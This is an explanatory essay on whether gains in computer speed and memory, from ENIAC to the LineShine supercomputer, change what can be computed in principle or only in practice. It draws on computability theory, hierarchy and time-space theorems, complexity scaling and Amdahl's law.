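# Does growth in computing speed and memory change what can be computed, or only how fast?

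## The question and the concepts it needs

People usually compare computers by how many operations they carry out each second and how much information they can hold in memory. Both have grown roughly a hundred-trillion-fold since the 1940s. Some people think a large modern computer does just what the first ones did, only sooner and with bigger inputs, while others think it does a different kind of thing. The dispute also matters for comparing brains with silicon chips, because they too differ in speed and memory, and anyone comparing them has to say whether such differences can add up to a difference in kind.

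### ENIAC and LineShine

The Moore School in Philadelphia built ENIAC, an electronic computer, for the US Army in the 1940s to calculate firing tables, which gunners used to aim. According to the American Physical Society, a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out one 60-second trajectory. The Moore School's differential analyzer, an older calculating machine, needed 15 minutes. ENIAC needed 30 seconds, half the shell's flight time. It did 5,000 additions or 360 multiplications of ten-digit numbers a second. Its rewritable electronic memory held 200 decimal digits, according to Communications of the ACM.

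LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, is first in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking of supercomputers (TOP500, 2026). It performed 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in the ranking's test, which is to solve a very large system of linear equations. It consists of 22,680 nodes, which are separate computers on a fast network. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a brain simulation run on LineShine, reports that each node has 576 gigabytes of memory. The whole machine therefore has about 13 petabytes (1.3 × 10¹⁶ bytes).

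By these figures, LineShine is about 440 trillion times as fast as ENIAC and has about 160 trillion times as much memory. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps compile the ranking, collected figures for some of the machines that led it in the years between the two. The memory sizes below, except ENIAC's, come from his *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026).

| Decade | Machine | Operations per second | What counts as an operation | Memory |
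|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | ENIAC | 5,000 | addition of ten-digit decimal numbers | 200 decimal digits (about 83 bytes) |
| 2010s | Sunway TaihuLight | 9.3 × 10¹⁶ | 64-bit arithmetic | 1.31 petabytes |
| 2020s | Fugaku | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 64-bit arithmetic | 4.85 petabytes |
| 2020s | Frontier | 1.35 × 10¹⁸ | 64-bit arithmetic | 9.6 petabytes |
| 2020s | LineShine | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 64-bit arithmetic | 13 petabytes |

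Over eight decades, speed has grown by an average factor of nearly 70 per decade, and memory by about 60. Growth at the top of the ranking has been slower recently, with LineShine only about 24 times as fast as TaihuLight, which led the list in 2017. This may be partly because growth has shifted to AI data centres. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the companies building them now take much of the supply of fast chips and memory. So although LineShine is the fastest machine on the list, it is very likely not the largest collection of computing hardware in the world.

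The speeds in the table measure different things. ENIAC's figure counts additions of ten-digit decimal numbers. The ranking counts FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number done each second. In this test each number takes up 64 bits (binary digits), or about 16 significant decimal digits. Computers can process shorter numbers faster. Dongarra puts LineShine's theoretical peak at 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic and at 40.2 × 10¹⁸ on 8-bit whole numbers, which can take only 256 different values. The choice of test makes an even bigger difference. On HPCG, a test in which the processors spend much of their time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory, LineShine reaches 0.022 × 10¹⁸, or one hundredth of its headline figure, according to the June list from TOP500 (2026). The gain over ENIAC's 5,000 additions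 a second therefore ranges from 4 trillion to 8 quadrillion times, depending on which figure is used. A factor of 2,000 would change hardly any conclusion about 80 years of growth, but it could easily change whether some computer has just "matched" some other system.

Besides speed and memory, the two machines differ in how people instruct them. Operators prepared ENIAC for a new problem by setting switches and plugging in cables. Its successors kept the program in memory along with the data. The Computer History Museum's *Birth of the Computer* treats this as the revolutionary step, since it replaced wiring with software that people could readily change. Storing programs in memory also made it easy for one program to take another as its input, as a compiler does when it translates a programmer's text into instructions for the machine. Whether this is a third kind of difference, or only a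 much quicker way of doing what the cables did, depends on how we define a computer in general, which requires a few concepts from theory.

### Steps, states and programs

ENIAC took 200 microseconds to do a single addition, or 5,000 a second, but Communications of the ACM also gives a figure of up to 50,000. The higher figure is possible because ENIAC had 20 accumulators, units that each stored a ten-digit number and could add another number to it. Each addition used two of them, one to send and one to receive, so ten additions could run at once. Operations that a machine can carry out at the same time are *parallel*. Steps are *serial* when each needs the result of the last. A long list of unrelated additions is parallel work, so ENIAC could do it at the higher rate. Calculating the path of a shell is largely serial, because the shell's position at each instant depends on its position an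 instant earlier, and extra accumulators don't shorten that chain of steps.

Most of LineShine's speed gain over ENIAC comes from parallelism. Its processors run at 1.55 billion ticks a second. If one addition took one tick, the best case, a chain of additions that each need the previous result would run about 310,000 times as fast as on ENIAC. The rest of the gain, a factor of more than a billion, comes from doing many operations at once. LineShine has 13.8 million processor cores, and in the ranking's test each completes about a hundred operations per tick. For a task whose steps must all run one after another, the gain since the 1940s is therefore about nine orders of magnitude smaller than the gain in the table.

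Mathematicians study what computers can do at all by using a simplified model. The standard one is the *Turing machine*, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or marked with a symbol, and a head that reads and writes one square at a time. A finite table of rules governs the head. For example, one rule might say that if the machine is in state 3 and the square holds a 1, it writes a 0, moves one square to the left and goes into state 7. The machine applies one rule after another until no rule fits, and its answer is what is then on the tape. The model is far too clumsy for practical use, but as far as anyone knows it can do every calculation that a person or a digital computer can do by following fixed rules.

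Turing also showed that one such machine can do the work of all the others. Its tape begins with a description of another machine's rules, followed by that machine's input, and it applies those rules to the input step by step. Engineers use the term *universal machine* more loosely, for any machine that can run any program, given enough time and memory. The teaching notes *Limits of Computing* point out that adding a new instruction to a chip therefore doesn't extend what it can compute, because a programmer can get the same effect, more slowly, with a sequence of old instructions. By the same reasoning, the stored program seems to add great convenience without extending what can be computed.

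No real computer has an endless tape. ENIAC's 200 digits of memory have 10²⁰⁰ possible states, and LineShine's memory has about 2 to the power of 10¹⁷. Strictly speaking, both are *finite-state machines*, which have a fixed amount of memory and so a fixed number of possible states. The usual textbook example is a turnstile, which has two states, locked and unlocked. The limit matters in practice because a computation may need more memory than the machine has. ENIAC's electronic memory could not hold two 150-digit numbers at the same time, so it could not multiply them in that memory at any speed. Operators could get around this by punching part of the work onto cards and feeding the cards back in, which in effect gave the machine more memory.

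Memory and speed can also partly substitute for each other. Feng and colleagues' simulation contains 100 trillion connections between model neurons. To save memory, they had LineShine regenerate connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them all.

The last two concepts describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, which computer scientists call n. Capitalising every word in a list takes work proportional to n, the number of words. Simple methods of sorting take work proportional to n². Both are cases of *polynomial* growth, in which the work rises as a fixed power of the size. With *exponential* growth, the work is multiplied by a fixed factor each time the size goes up by one. If the work is 2ⁿ, one more item doubles it. For n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, or two seconds at ENIAC's speed. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰,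 which would take LineShine some 18,000 years at the speed of its ranking test. In *Self-Organizing Systems* (1962), the mathematician Hans Bremermann described this problem in artificial intelligence, where the search for a proof, or for the solution to a problem, leads to exponentially growing trees of possibilities. He concluded that the speed of future supercomputers alone would not remove the difficulty, provided that a physical limit he had conjectured on the rate of data processing was real.

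### Four meanings of "qualitative"

The claim that a faster computer is "qualitatively" different from a slower one can mean at least four things, and it can be true in one sense and false in another.

The strictest kind of difference is a difference *in principle*, where one machine computes a function that another could not compute even with unlimited time and memory. (A function is any rule that assigns one output to each input.) A music box with a faster crank and a longer cylinder still cannot add two numbers, because it has no way to take numbers as input. Since the definition already allows both machines unlimited time and memory, more speed and memory alone cannot create a difference in principle between two universal machines.

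A difference *in practice* is much easier to find. It exists when one machine solves a problem that another cannot solve with the memory it has, or cannot solve before somebody needs the answer. A forecast of Tuesday's weather, for example, is useless if it comes out on Wednesday, however accurate it is. Deadlines depend on people and circumstances, so the same two machines can differ in practice for one user and not for another. Twenty hours per trajectory is acceptable to somebody who wants a single trajectory for a textbook, but too slow for an army that needs whole tables of them for each new gun.

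Two ways of solving a problem differ *in scaling* when the time or memory one needs grows more slowly with the size of the problem. Finding a name in a telephone book by reading from the first page takes twice as long when the book doubles in length. Someone who opens the book in the middle, sees which half the name must be in, and repeats this with the remaining half needs only one more look. Reading faster shortens the page-by-page search, but the search still takes twice as long when the book doubles. Better scaling usually comes from a better algorithm (step-by-step method), which a slow machine can often run too.

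The last meaning is a difference *in behaviour*, where a new kind of performance appears once a quantity such as speed, memory or training passes some level. The drawings in a flip book look like separate pictures when the pages turn slowly, but like a moving figure at a dozen or so pages a second. This is the loosest of the four meanings, because it depends on what counts as a new kind of performance. The drawings in the flip book do not change, and the threshold depends at least partly on the viewer's perception.

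### Two opposing claims

The case for "only more of the same" is that all hardware differences between computers come down to speed and memory, and that people can always add more of both. *Limits of Computing* calls the first claim the universality principle, which says that all computers can compute the same functions, though some are faster or have more memory. The notes describe the principle as firmly believed but not proved, which is fair, since it covers every computer anyone might ever build. The physicist David Deutsch has applied the same idea to minds. The first claim is hard to fault as an account of what machines can do in principle. The second is about practice and is much harder to defend, because nobody can add enough speed to get through 2ⁿ steps once n is in the hundreds.

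The opposing view is that a large enough change in quantity is a change in kind. Its best-known advocate among engineers is Richard Hamming, a mathematician who worked on computing at Bell Telephone Laboratories from 1946. Hamming (1997) recalls in *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* that in the early days people repeatedly told him computers were just large, fast desk calculators and that a person could do by hand anything a machine could do. He answered that a change by a factor of ten typically "produces fundamentally new effects", and that computers were faster than hand calculation by many such factors. He held this view by December 1961, when he told a symposium that the gain in speed was already at least a millionfold, according to *In 1961 Dr. Richard W. Hamming Predicted The Harmful Effects*, a retelling on the blog Stuff Nobody Cares About.

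Hamming and his colleagues disagreed less than his irritation suggests. They were talking about what is possible in principle and he was talking about practice and behaviour, so they could both be right. His answer also covers accuracy, reliability and cost as well as speed. It is a rule of thumb, and he gives no measurements and no test for what makes an effect fundamentally new. Taken literally, it implies that about fourteen such changes lie between ENIAC and LineShine, which should be visible in the record of what people used computers for.

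In Hamming's stories from the period, speed changed how engineers worked in one case, but slow hand calculation was enough in another. Early mechanical analog computers, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as the turning of a shaft, took about half an hour to solve a set of equations. Later electronic ones showed the solution on a screen at once, so an engineer who changed a setting saw the curve change and got a "feel" for the problem that the slower machines could not easily have given. This new way of working depended a great deal on speed. But when test missiles kept breaking up in flight in the late 1940s, Hamming had no computer that could handle a whole trajectory quickly, so he had a woman with a desk calculator work through seven equations for a short stretch of the flight. Her figures showed that the missile's pitching and yawing motions were feeding energy into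 each other. Hand calculation was enough because the engineers needed only a short stretch. If the fault had built up over the entire flight, the same equations and method would still have revealed it, but perhaps not in time to save the project.

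## What theory says more time and more memory can compute

The woman with the desk calculator worked through the same equations a computer would have used, only more slowly. Any universal machine can likewise do the work of any other digital computer, provided it has enough memory. This is the main reason to think that speed alone never changes what can be computed in principle.

### Repeating a fast machine's steps on a slow one

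At each tick of its clock, a digital computer is in some state, made up of the contents of its memory and the settings of its processors. Its circuits follow a fixed rule that determines the next state from the current one. Suppose a slow universal machine has a written description of a fast machine's rule and enough memory to hold a copy of its state. The slow machine can apply the rule to the copy again and again, once for each tick of the fast machine. The copy starts out identical to the fast machine's state, and the same rule applied to the same state gives the same result, so the two match after every tick. If the fast machine ever stops with an answer, the slow one therefore reaches the same answer.

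The slow machine can imitate LineShine's 13.8 million parallel cores by simulating each step one core at a time. It has to keep all the old values until it has simulated that step for every core. Otherwise, some cores would use values that the others had not yet produced at that point in the real run.

At 5,000 operations a second, ENIAC would take 440 trillion seconds, or about 14 million years, to repeat one second of LineShine's ranking test. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it counts a 64-bit multiplication as a single ENIAC addition and assumes that ENIAC has an extra 13 petabytes of memory.

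In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) points out that a quantum computer can compute exactly the same functions as an ordinary one. So can a "nondeterministic" machine, an imaginary device that always guesses right when it has a choice. These designs can change the running time by at most an exponential factor.

The argument leaves out the world outside the machine. The copy goes through the right states in the right order, but not at the right times. A computer that steers a missile gets its next reading from the missile, which does not slow down when the computer is slow. Speed can therefore decide whether a computer can do a job in practice, even though it doesn't change what the computer can compute in principle.

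### What a fixed memory rules out

More time can make up for a lack of speed, but not for a lack of memory. A machine with b bits of memory, including whatever it uses to keep track of its place in the computation, has 2ᵇ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ᵇ steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state. It then repeats the same sequence of states forever, so giving it more time doesn't help.

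The limit shows up even in a simple task, checking that the brackets in a formula match. A machine can read the formula once from left to right and count the open brackets, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. For (()()) the count goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. The brackets match if the count never falls below zero and finishes at zero. A counter with b bits holds the numbers from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1, so it can handle nesting to a depth of 2ᵇ − 1, which is 255 for 8 bits. One more opening bracket sends the counter back to 0, so the machine would accept 256 opening brackets with no closing bracket as matched.

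Using the same 8 bits more cleverly does not help. There are 257 strings made up of 0 to 256 opening brackets, but the machine has only 256 states, so at least two of the strings must leave it in the same state. If those are the strings with 3 and 200 brackets, adding three closing brackets to each balances the first but not the second. Because the machine was in the same state before it read the closing brackets, it gives the same answer for both strings and is wrong about one of them. A machine a billion times as fast would make the same mistake, because the argument does not depend on how much time the machine has.

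The limit hardly matters in practice for matching one kind of bracket. A 64-bit counter reaches 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a machine that read one opening bracket at every tick of LineShine's clock would need about 380 years to overflow it. The limit matters more with two kinds of bracket, because counting is not enough to catch errors like ([)], which has the right number of each kind in the wrong order. The machine has to remember the kind of every open bracket, which takes one bit each, so 64 bits handle only about 64 levels of nesting.

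External storage removes the limit. Suppose the machine can write on a strip of paper, one digit to a square, which makes it essentially a Turing machine. It keeps its count on the strip in binary. To add 1, it starts at the right-hand end and moves left, changing every 1 it meets to a 0, until it comes to a 0 or a blank square, where it writes a 1. Subtraction works similarly. Both operations need only a few bits of internal memory, however long the number gets, so the machine can now check brackets nested to any depth.

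Turing assumed that somebody can always add more paper, that the paper keeps what is written on it, and that the machine can reach any part of it. Moving one square at a time is slow, but it works at any distance. Fixed-length addresses would limit memory again, because a 64-bit address can distinguish only 2⁶⁴ places. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, describe Turing's assumption that at every moment his machine has taken a finite number of steps and used a finite amount of memory, but that both can keep growing without limit.

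No physical machine can do that. Reilly and Lloyd use a theorem of quantum mechanics that limits the number of operations in a time t to 2Et/πħ, where E is the energy available and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One joule therefore allows at most about 6 × 10³³ operations a second. They also calculate that correcting errors uses up clean, non-random bits, and that the number used grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. A 14-million-year run would therefore need a great deal of fresh memory to stay correct, even if the program itself needed very little.

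The 8-bit machine's failure is a practical limit, since extra memory would fix it. But it is harder to overcome than slowness, because waiting longer doesn't help.

### Budgets that grow with the problem

The bracket example compares fixed amounts of memory. The *hierarchy theorems*, which are the general results on what more time or memory can compute, compare limits that grow with n, the length of the input.

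*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) states the theorem for memory. If a small budget s(n) and a large budget S(n) are both at least n, and the ratio s(n)/S(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, as n²/n³ does, then some problem can be solved within the large budget but not within the small one. The theorem for time, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, needs a slightly wider gap. Its usual form, for time budgets t(n) and T(n), requires t(n) log t(n) divided by T(n) to shrink towards zero. In both theorems, a machine must also be able to compute the large budget without exceeding it.

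The proof for time builds a program D that gives a different answer from every program that keeps to the small budget, on at least one input. D takes the text of a program, runs that program on its own text while counting steps, and then gives the opposite answer. If D reaches its own budget T(n) before the program has finished, it answers no. Suppose that some program Q solves the same problem as D within the small budget. Q's text can be made long enough for D to have time to finish running Q, because anyone can pad a program with comments that have no effect. When D is given this text, it gives the opposite of Q's answer, so Q does not solve D's problem. The logarithm accounts for the extra steps D needs to imitate another program and keep count. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal* argument because, if you list all programs down the side of a table and all their texts along the top,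 D differs from each program at the entry on the diagonal.

A fixed speed-up only moves this failure to longer inputs. Let the small budget be n² steps and the large one n³, and run Q on a machine 440 trillion times as fast. Q can now take 440 trillion times n² steps in the time it was allowed before. But n³ is still larger once n is above 440 trillion, so Q fails as before if its text contains enough comments (the logarithm makes the required length somewhat greater). The theorem rules out nothing for a machine that only receives shorter inputs, so it is a result about scaling and is of little use in choosing between two real computers.

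Hartmanis and Stearns also proved the *linear speed-up theorem* in 1965, which makes fixed factors look even less important. Any Turing machine that runs for much longer than it takes to read its input can be redesigned to run twice as fast, or a thousand times as fast. The new machine packs m neighbouring squares of the old tape into one, with a separate symbol for every possible combination. It reads the packed square under its head and the ones on either side, then finds in an enormous rule table what the old machine would have done in its next m steps. This takes about eight moves, so the new machine is about m/8 times as fast. Engineers do much the same thing when they build a processor that handles 64 bits at a time instead of one.

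The speedup requires a larger machine. If the original tape uses two symbols, the packed tape needs 2ᵐ. Matching the gain from ENIAC to LineShine would take an m of about 3.5 × 10¹⁵, and nobody could build a machine with 2ᵐ symbols for an m that large. Still, the theorem explains why the hierarchy theorems have to be about growth. If the designer can choose how much happens in one step, a constant factor in the number of steps is a poor measure of how hard the problem is.

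The problem that D solves was constructed only for the proof. For most problems that people care about, the limits on scaling are conjectures, which could turn out to be false. One of the best known is the *exponential time hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed around 25 years ago. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of the variables. The hypothesis is that every method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. In autumn 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that Impagliazzo and Paturi were helping to organise an independent review, along with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis.

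In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) take the refutation as established and extend it to every problem that a nondeterministic machine can solve in t steps. The claimed method for 3-SAT takes about 2 to the power n/√(log n) steps, ignoring constants. With a million variables, the exponent falls from a million to about 220,000. This would be a real difference in scaling, but large problems would remain hopeless on any hardware. A result of this kind can't overturn the hierarchy theorems, because they have been proved.

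### Exchanging time for memory

A computation that takes t steps can write on at most about t squares of tape. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that it can be done with about t/log t squares, which remained the best general result for half a century. Williams lowered this to about √(t log t). For a computation of a trillion steps, again leaving constants aside, the older result gives 25 billion squares and the new one about 6 million. Williams writes that he found this very surprising, since researchers had long believed that no such saving was possible.

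The idea is to recompute results instead of storing them. Williams divides the computation into blocks of b steps. A machine can't move far along its tapes in b steps, so each block involves only a short piece of each tape. How the last block ends depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks: the one immediately before it and, for each tape, the most recent one that used the same piece. Those blocks depend on a few earlier ones in turn, and so on back to the input. The dependencies form a tree about t/b levels deep, in which the same block can appear many times.

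Williams saves memory by evaluating this tree with a method that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024. The method reuses one area of about b bits for all t/b levels and adds only about log b bits for each level. The total is about b + (t/b) log b bits, which is smallest when b is around √(t log t). The obvious method saves nothing, because it keeps a result of about b bits at every level, or about t bits in total. *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (2026) traces Cook and Mertz's method to work on catalytic computation, in which a program borrows memory that is already full of other data and has to leave the data as it found them.

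One consequence is that some problems solvable with n squares of memory take close to n² steps, so a given amount of memory can solve more problems than the same amount of time. If every problem solvable with n squares could be solved in n^1.9 steps, Williams's method would solve them all in roughly n^0.95 squares, apart from a logarithmic factor, which the hierarchy theorem for memory rules out. Williams gives the example of deciding whether a given program stops on a given input without using more than k squares of memory. Most researchers expect that some problems solvable with n squares take more steps than any power of n, but this is still an open question, known as P versus PSPACE.

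Williams's method is far too slow to let a laptop do its present work with much less memory. For blocks of b steps, a single evaluation in the Cook–Mertz method takes time exponential in b, and b is about 6 million for a trillion-step computation. Williams's method also has to try every possible pattern of tape movements and discard the inconsistent ones. In addition, he proved his result for Turing machines with several tapes. Ordinary computers can jump to any address in memory, and he does not know how to extend the proof to them unless the order of the jumps can be worked out in advance.

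The memory savings vary across other models. Shalunov (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, proves a similar bound of about √(s log s) bits for evaluating a logic circuit with s gates. For quantum machines and machines that use random numbers, *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) proves a weaker bound, t/√(log t). For a trillion steps that is about 160 billion squares, a sixfold saving.

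### A table with every reply

The opposite exchange, using more memory to save time, is much older. The Army's firing tables, for example, contained calculations done in advance, so a gunner only had to find the right line. In principle, a table could go much further and store everything a person might say in a conversation.

Aaronson imagines a judge typing messages to somebody to decide whether there is a mind at the other end. People decide this quickly, so one can safely assume that the two exchange no more than 10²⁰ bits. A table could then list every possible history of such a conversation and, next to each, what a particular person would reply. A machine with this table would pass any test of this kind that the person would pass, just by looking up each reply. Since the table is finite, even a finite-state machine could do this. The philosopher Ned Block and several others had discussed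 such machines before Aaronson, mostly in debates about whether a computer that behaves intelligently really understands anything.

The table would be very large even for a short exchange. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, enough for the letters, a space and some punctuation, a conversation of 200 characters, about three lines of print, has 32²⁰⁰ or about 10³⁰¹ possible histories. LineShine's memory could hold the table for histories of up to ten characters. Each further character makes the table 32 times as large. Aaronson quotes a cosmological limit of roughly 10¹²² bits on any observable process, and a table of that size would cover histories of about 80 characters.

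Most of those histories are gibberish, and leaving them out would shrink the table. Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, so there would be around 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sensible conversations of 200 characters. LineShine could then handle a little over 50 characters, as long as the judge did not type any nonsense. The table also doesn't save the work of thinking up the replies, because somebody or something has to fill in all the entries beforehand, even those that are never used.

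Aaronson concludes from this only that anyone who thinks a computer could never pass such a test cannot argue that the task is uncomputable, because the table is computable. They would have to argue that passing the test, or finding a program that passes it, takes an impossible amount of time, memory or program text. He sees no good evidence for such a claim and little hope of proving it, because mathematicians have not yet proved even far simpler statements about the resources that computations need.

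Aaronson also argues that efficiency should matter to philosophers. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. "The first prime after that one" also picks out exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually print it, but nobody would call it a known prime. Aaronson thinks the best explanation is that we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the known prime, but no method that is provably fast for the next one. So at least part of what we mean by knowing something seems to be the ability to produce the answer in a reasonable time.

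He means the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth. He places it between small quantitative gaps, such as n steps against 2n, which depend too much on the details of the technology, and the gap between finite and infinite, which ignores most of what we care about. By this standard, even the 440-trillion-fold gain from ENIAC to LineShine is small, because it is a fixed factor that does not grow with the problem. The gain still matters in practice, since a computation that takes LineShine one second would take ENIAC about 14 million years.

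One objection is that the line between polynomial and exponential is in the wrong place. Aaronson concedes that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential but would be far quicker in practice than one taking n^10,000. The exponential method needs about 22,000 steps when n is a billion, while the polynomial one needs more than 10³⁰¹⁰ even when n is 2. He replies that such cases are rare, and that polynomial methods have usually turned out to be practical, unlike exponential ones. This pattern is drawn from the algorithms people have found so far, and he thinks the reason for it is an interesting question.

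Philosophers can also object that the size of the table is irrelevant. If the question is what understanding is, an imaginary machine that behaves perfectly and understands nothing is a counterexample to any purely behavioural answer, even if it could not fit in the universe. Critics of such thought experiments reply that a compact program with the same behaviour would have to contain concepts and some ability to learn and reason, because nothing else could explain how it uses so little memory. Taken literally, this would mean that the compact program has a mind *because* it is compact. Aaronson finds this idea extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. The weaker claim that compactness is evidence of how a program works inside is easier to defend.

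A harder problem for Aaronson's approach is that growth rates describe what happens as n increases without limit, but human conversations have limited length. For any fixed maximum length, there is a single table of fixed size. Aaronson answers that one can still ask how the required resources would grow with the length of the test, to the extent that longer and longer tests make sense. But people have finite lives and memories, so beyond some length there is no fact about what a person would have replied, and the growth rate depends on how one chooses to imagine those replies.

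## How far a faster machine reaches on harder problems

A faster computer can solve the same problems sooner or larger problems in the same time. How much larger depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem.

### The largest problem that fits in an hour

Suppose an old machine can sort 10,000 records in an hour and a new one is ten times as fast. If the work grows in proportion to n, the number of records, the new machine sorts 100,000 in an hour, as the textbook chapter *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?* points out. If the work grows as n², it sorts only about 31,600, because sorting 3.16 times as many records takes ten times as much work.

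Suppose a method takes f(n) steps on a problem of size n, and n is the largest size the old machine can finish in an hour. A machine S times as fast can do S times as many steps in that hour, so its largest size n′ satisfies f(n′) = S × f(n). If f(n) is nᵏ, then n′ is n multiplied by the k-th root of S. If f(n) is 2ⁿ, then 2 to the power n′ equals S × 2ⁿ, so n′ = n + log₂ S. A faster machine therefore multiplies the reachable size when the number of steps grows polynomially, but only adds a fixed amount to it when the number of steps grows exponentially.

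| Steps needed | 1,000 times as fast | 10¹² times as fast | ENIAC to LineShine (4.4 × 10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | size × 1,000 | size × 10¹² | size × 4.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| n² | size × 31.6 | size × 1,000,000 | size × 21 million |
| n³ | size × 10 | size × 10,000 | size × 76,000 |
| 2ⁿ | size + 10 | size + 40 | size + 49 |

The column for a thousandfold speedup comes from Garey and Johnson's *Computers and Intractability* (1979), the standard textbook on hard problems, and the other columns follow from the same formula. ENIAC could do 18 million additions in an hour, enough for a 2ⁿ method to handle 24 items. LineShine could handle 72 in an hour at the speed of its ranking test. With an n³ method, the limit rises from 262 items to about 20 million between the same two machines. The row for n also assumes that memory has grown, since a list a trillion times as long needs a trillion times as much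 storage.

These differences are practical, because the faster machine runs the same method and the number of steps still grows in the same way. A method whose steps grow more slowly can help far more than a faster machine. With a method that took only 2 to the power n/2 steps, ENIAC could handle 48 items in its hour instead of 24. Handling 48 items in an hour with the old method would require a machine 17 million times as fast.

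Exponential growth does little harm while n is small. Garey and Johnson note that a method with 2ⁿ steps takes fewer steps than one with n⁵ for all sizes up to 20. According to *Orders of Magnitude*, a web page of such calculations, a 2ⁿ method also takes fewer steps than an n¹¹ method on every problem that needs fewer than 2⁶⁴ operations. So the last row of the table matters only to people whose problems are no longer small.

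### When the worst case is misleading

Theorists usually judge a method by how long it takes on the hardest input of each size. A running time of 2ⁿ therefore means only that at least one input of size n takes that long, and most inputs might be much easier. Garey and Johnson cite the simplex method, which finds the best way to divide up resources when all the constraints are linear. Mathematicians have built inputs on which it takes exponential time, but it has usually run quickly in practice. Another example is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Many people already considered it well solved in 1979, even though the best programs for it took exponential time in the worst case.

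Garey and Johnson thought such cases were quite rare. Much of their book is about *NP-complete* problems, a large family whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. A polynomial method for any one of them would give polynomial methods for all. Most researchers believe that there is no such method, but nobody has proved it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. (Strictly, the NP-complete version asks whether there is a trip shorter than a given length.)

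Checking every possible trip is practical only for small numbers of cities. Even if a machine could measure a whole trip in one operation, in an hour ENIAC could check all the trips for only 11 cities and LineShine for only 23. The program Concorde, which rules out huge numbers of trips without checking them, found the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in 2004. Typical instances are clearly much easier than you would expect from the number of trips, but they still become hard. Johnson (2012) reports in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* that Concorde's median running time on random points in a square seems to grow exponentially with √n. If, for illustration, the time doubled whenever √n rose by one, a machine 1,000 times as fast could go from 10,000 cities to about 12,100. That is a much larger gain than ten extra cities, but well short of the factor of ten that an n³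 method would give.

Programs for satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT also do far better on many practical instances than the worst case suggests. But some problems appear to be hard for typical inputs too, and cryptographers look for them. In 1955 the mathematician John Nash told the US National Security Agency, in letters that Johnson describes, that finding the key to almost any sufficiently complex cipher should take time exponential in the length of the key. Nobody has proved that such ciphers exist. Nash proposed one of his own, which modern researchers have found easy to break, so a problem that looks hard on average may just not have been studied enough.

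People can also settle for an answer that is close to the best one. If a detour is never shorter than the direct route, as with real distances, Nicos Christofides's polynomial-time method for the salesman's problem always finds a trip at most 1.5 times the shortest length. For the knapsack problem, users can make the error as small as they like, and the running time grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

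For other problems, finding a nearly right answer is as hard as finding the best one. Suppose the salesman's "distances" are ticket prices, which can be anything. Some pairs of his n towns are joined by a direct road, and deciding whether a round trip can visit every town once using only these roads is an NP-complete problem. Let a ticket cost 1 between towns joined by a road and 1,000n between any other two. If the round trip exists, the cheapest tour costs n, and if not, it costs more than 1,000n. A method that always found a tour costing at most 1,000 times the cheapest would therefore show whether the round trip exists. The same argument works for any constant factor. These are again worst-case results, and Johnson adds that many approximate methods do much better in practice than their guarantees. Some tasks have no useful near-misses, such as finding a decryption key, because a key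 with one wrong digit normally produces gibberish.

Repeated attempts help when each has a fair chance of success and a success is easy to recognise. If a random starting point leads to a solution one time in a thousand, 5,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of finding one. But the chance per attempt must not shrink too quickly as the problem grows. If it halves with every added item, the number of attempts needed doubles, and the running time is exponential again.

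### Faster steps and more steps at once

The table uses a single speedup S, but extra processors speed up only parallel work, such as independent attempts, and not serial steps.

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much extra processors speed up a job when they can share only part of the work. Suppose a job takes 20 hours on one processor, and any number of processors can share 19 of those hours, but the other hour is serial, meaning that only one processor can do it. With N processors the job takes 1 + 19/N hours. Ten processors make it 6.9 times as fast, 100 make it 16.8 times as fast and 1,000 make it 19.6 times as fast. The speedup can never exceed 20 times, because the serial hour remains. For LineShine's 13.8 million cores to make a 20-hour job even 6.9 million times as fast, half the speedup they could give if all the work were shared, the serial part could last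 only about 5 milliseconds.

This result, *Amdahl's law*, applies when the job stays the same size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually run bigger jobs. If the serial part still takes one hour and 1,000 processors share the work for the other 19 hours, the machine finishes in 20 hours a job that would take one processor 19,001 hours, about 950 times as long. Many simulations are like this, because a finer grid adds parallel work. But Gustafson's argument doesn't apply when someone needs a particular job to finish sooner, or when the serial part grows along with the job.

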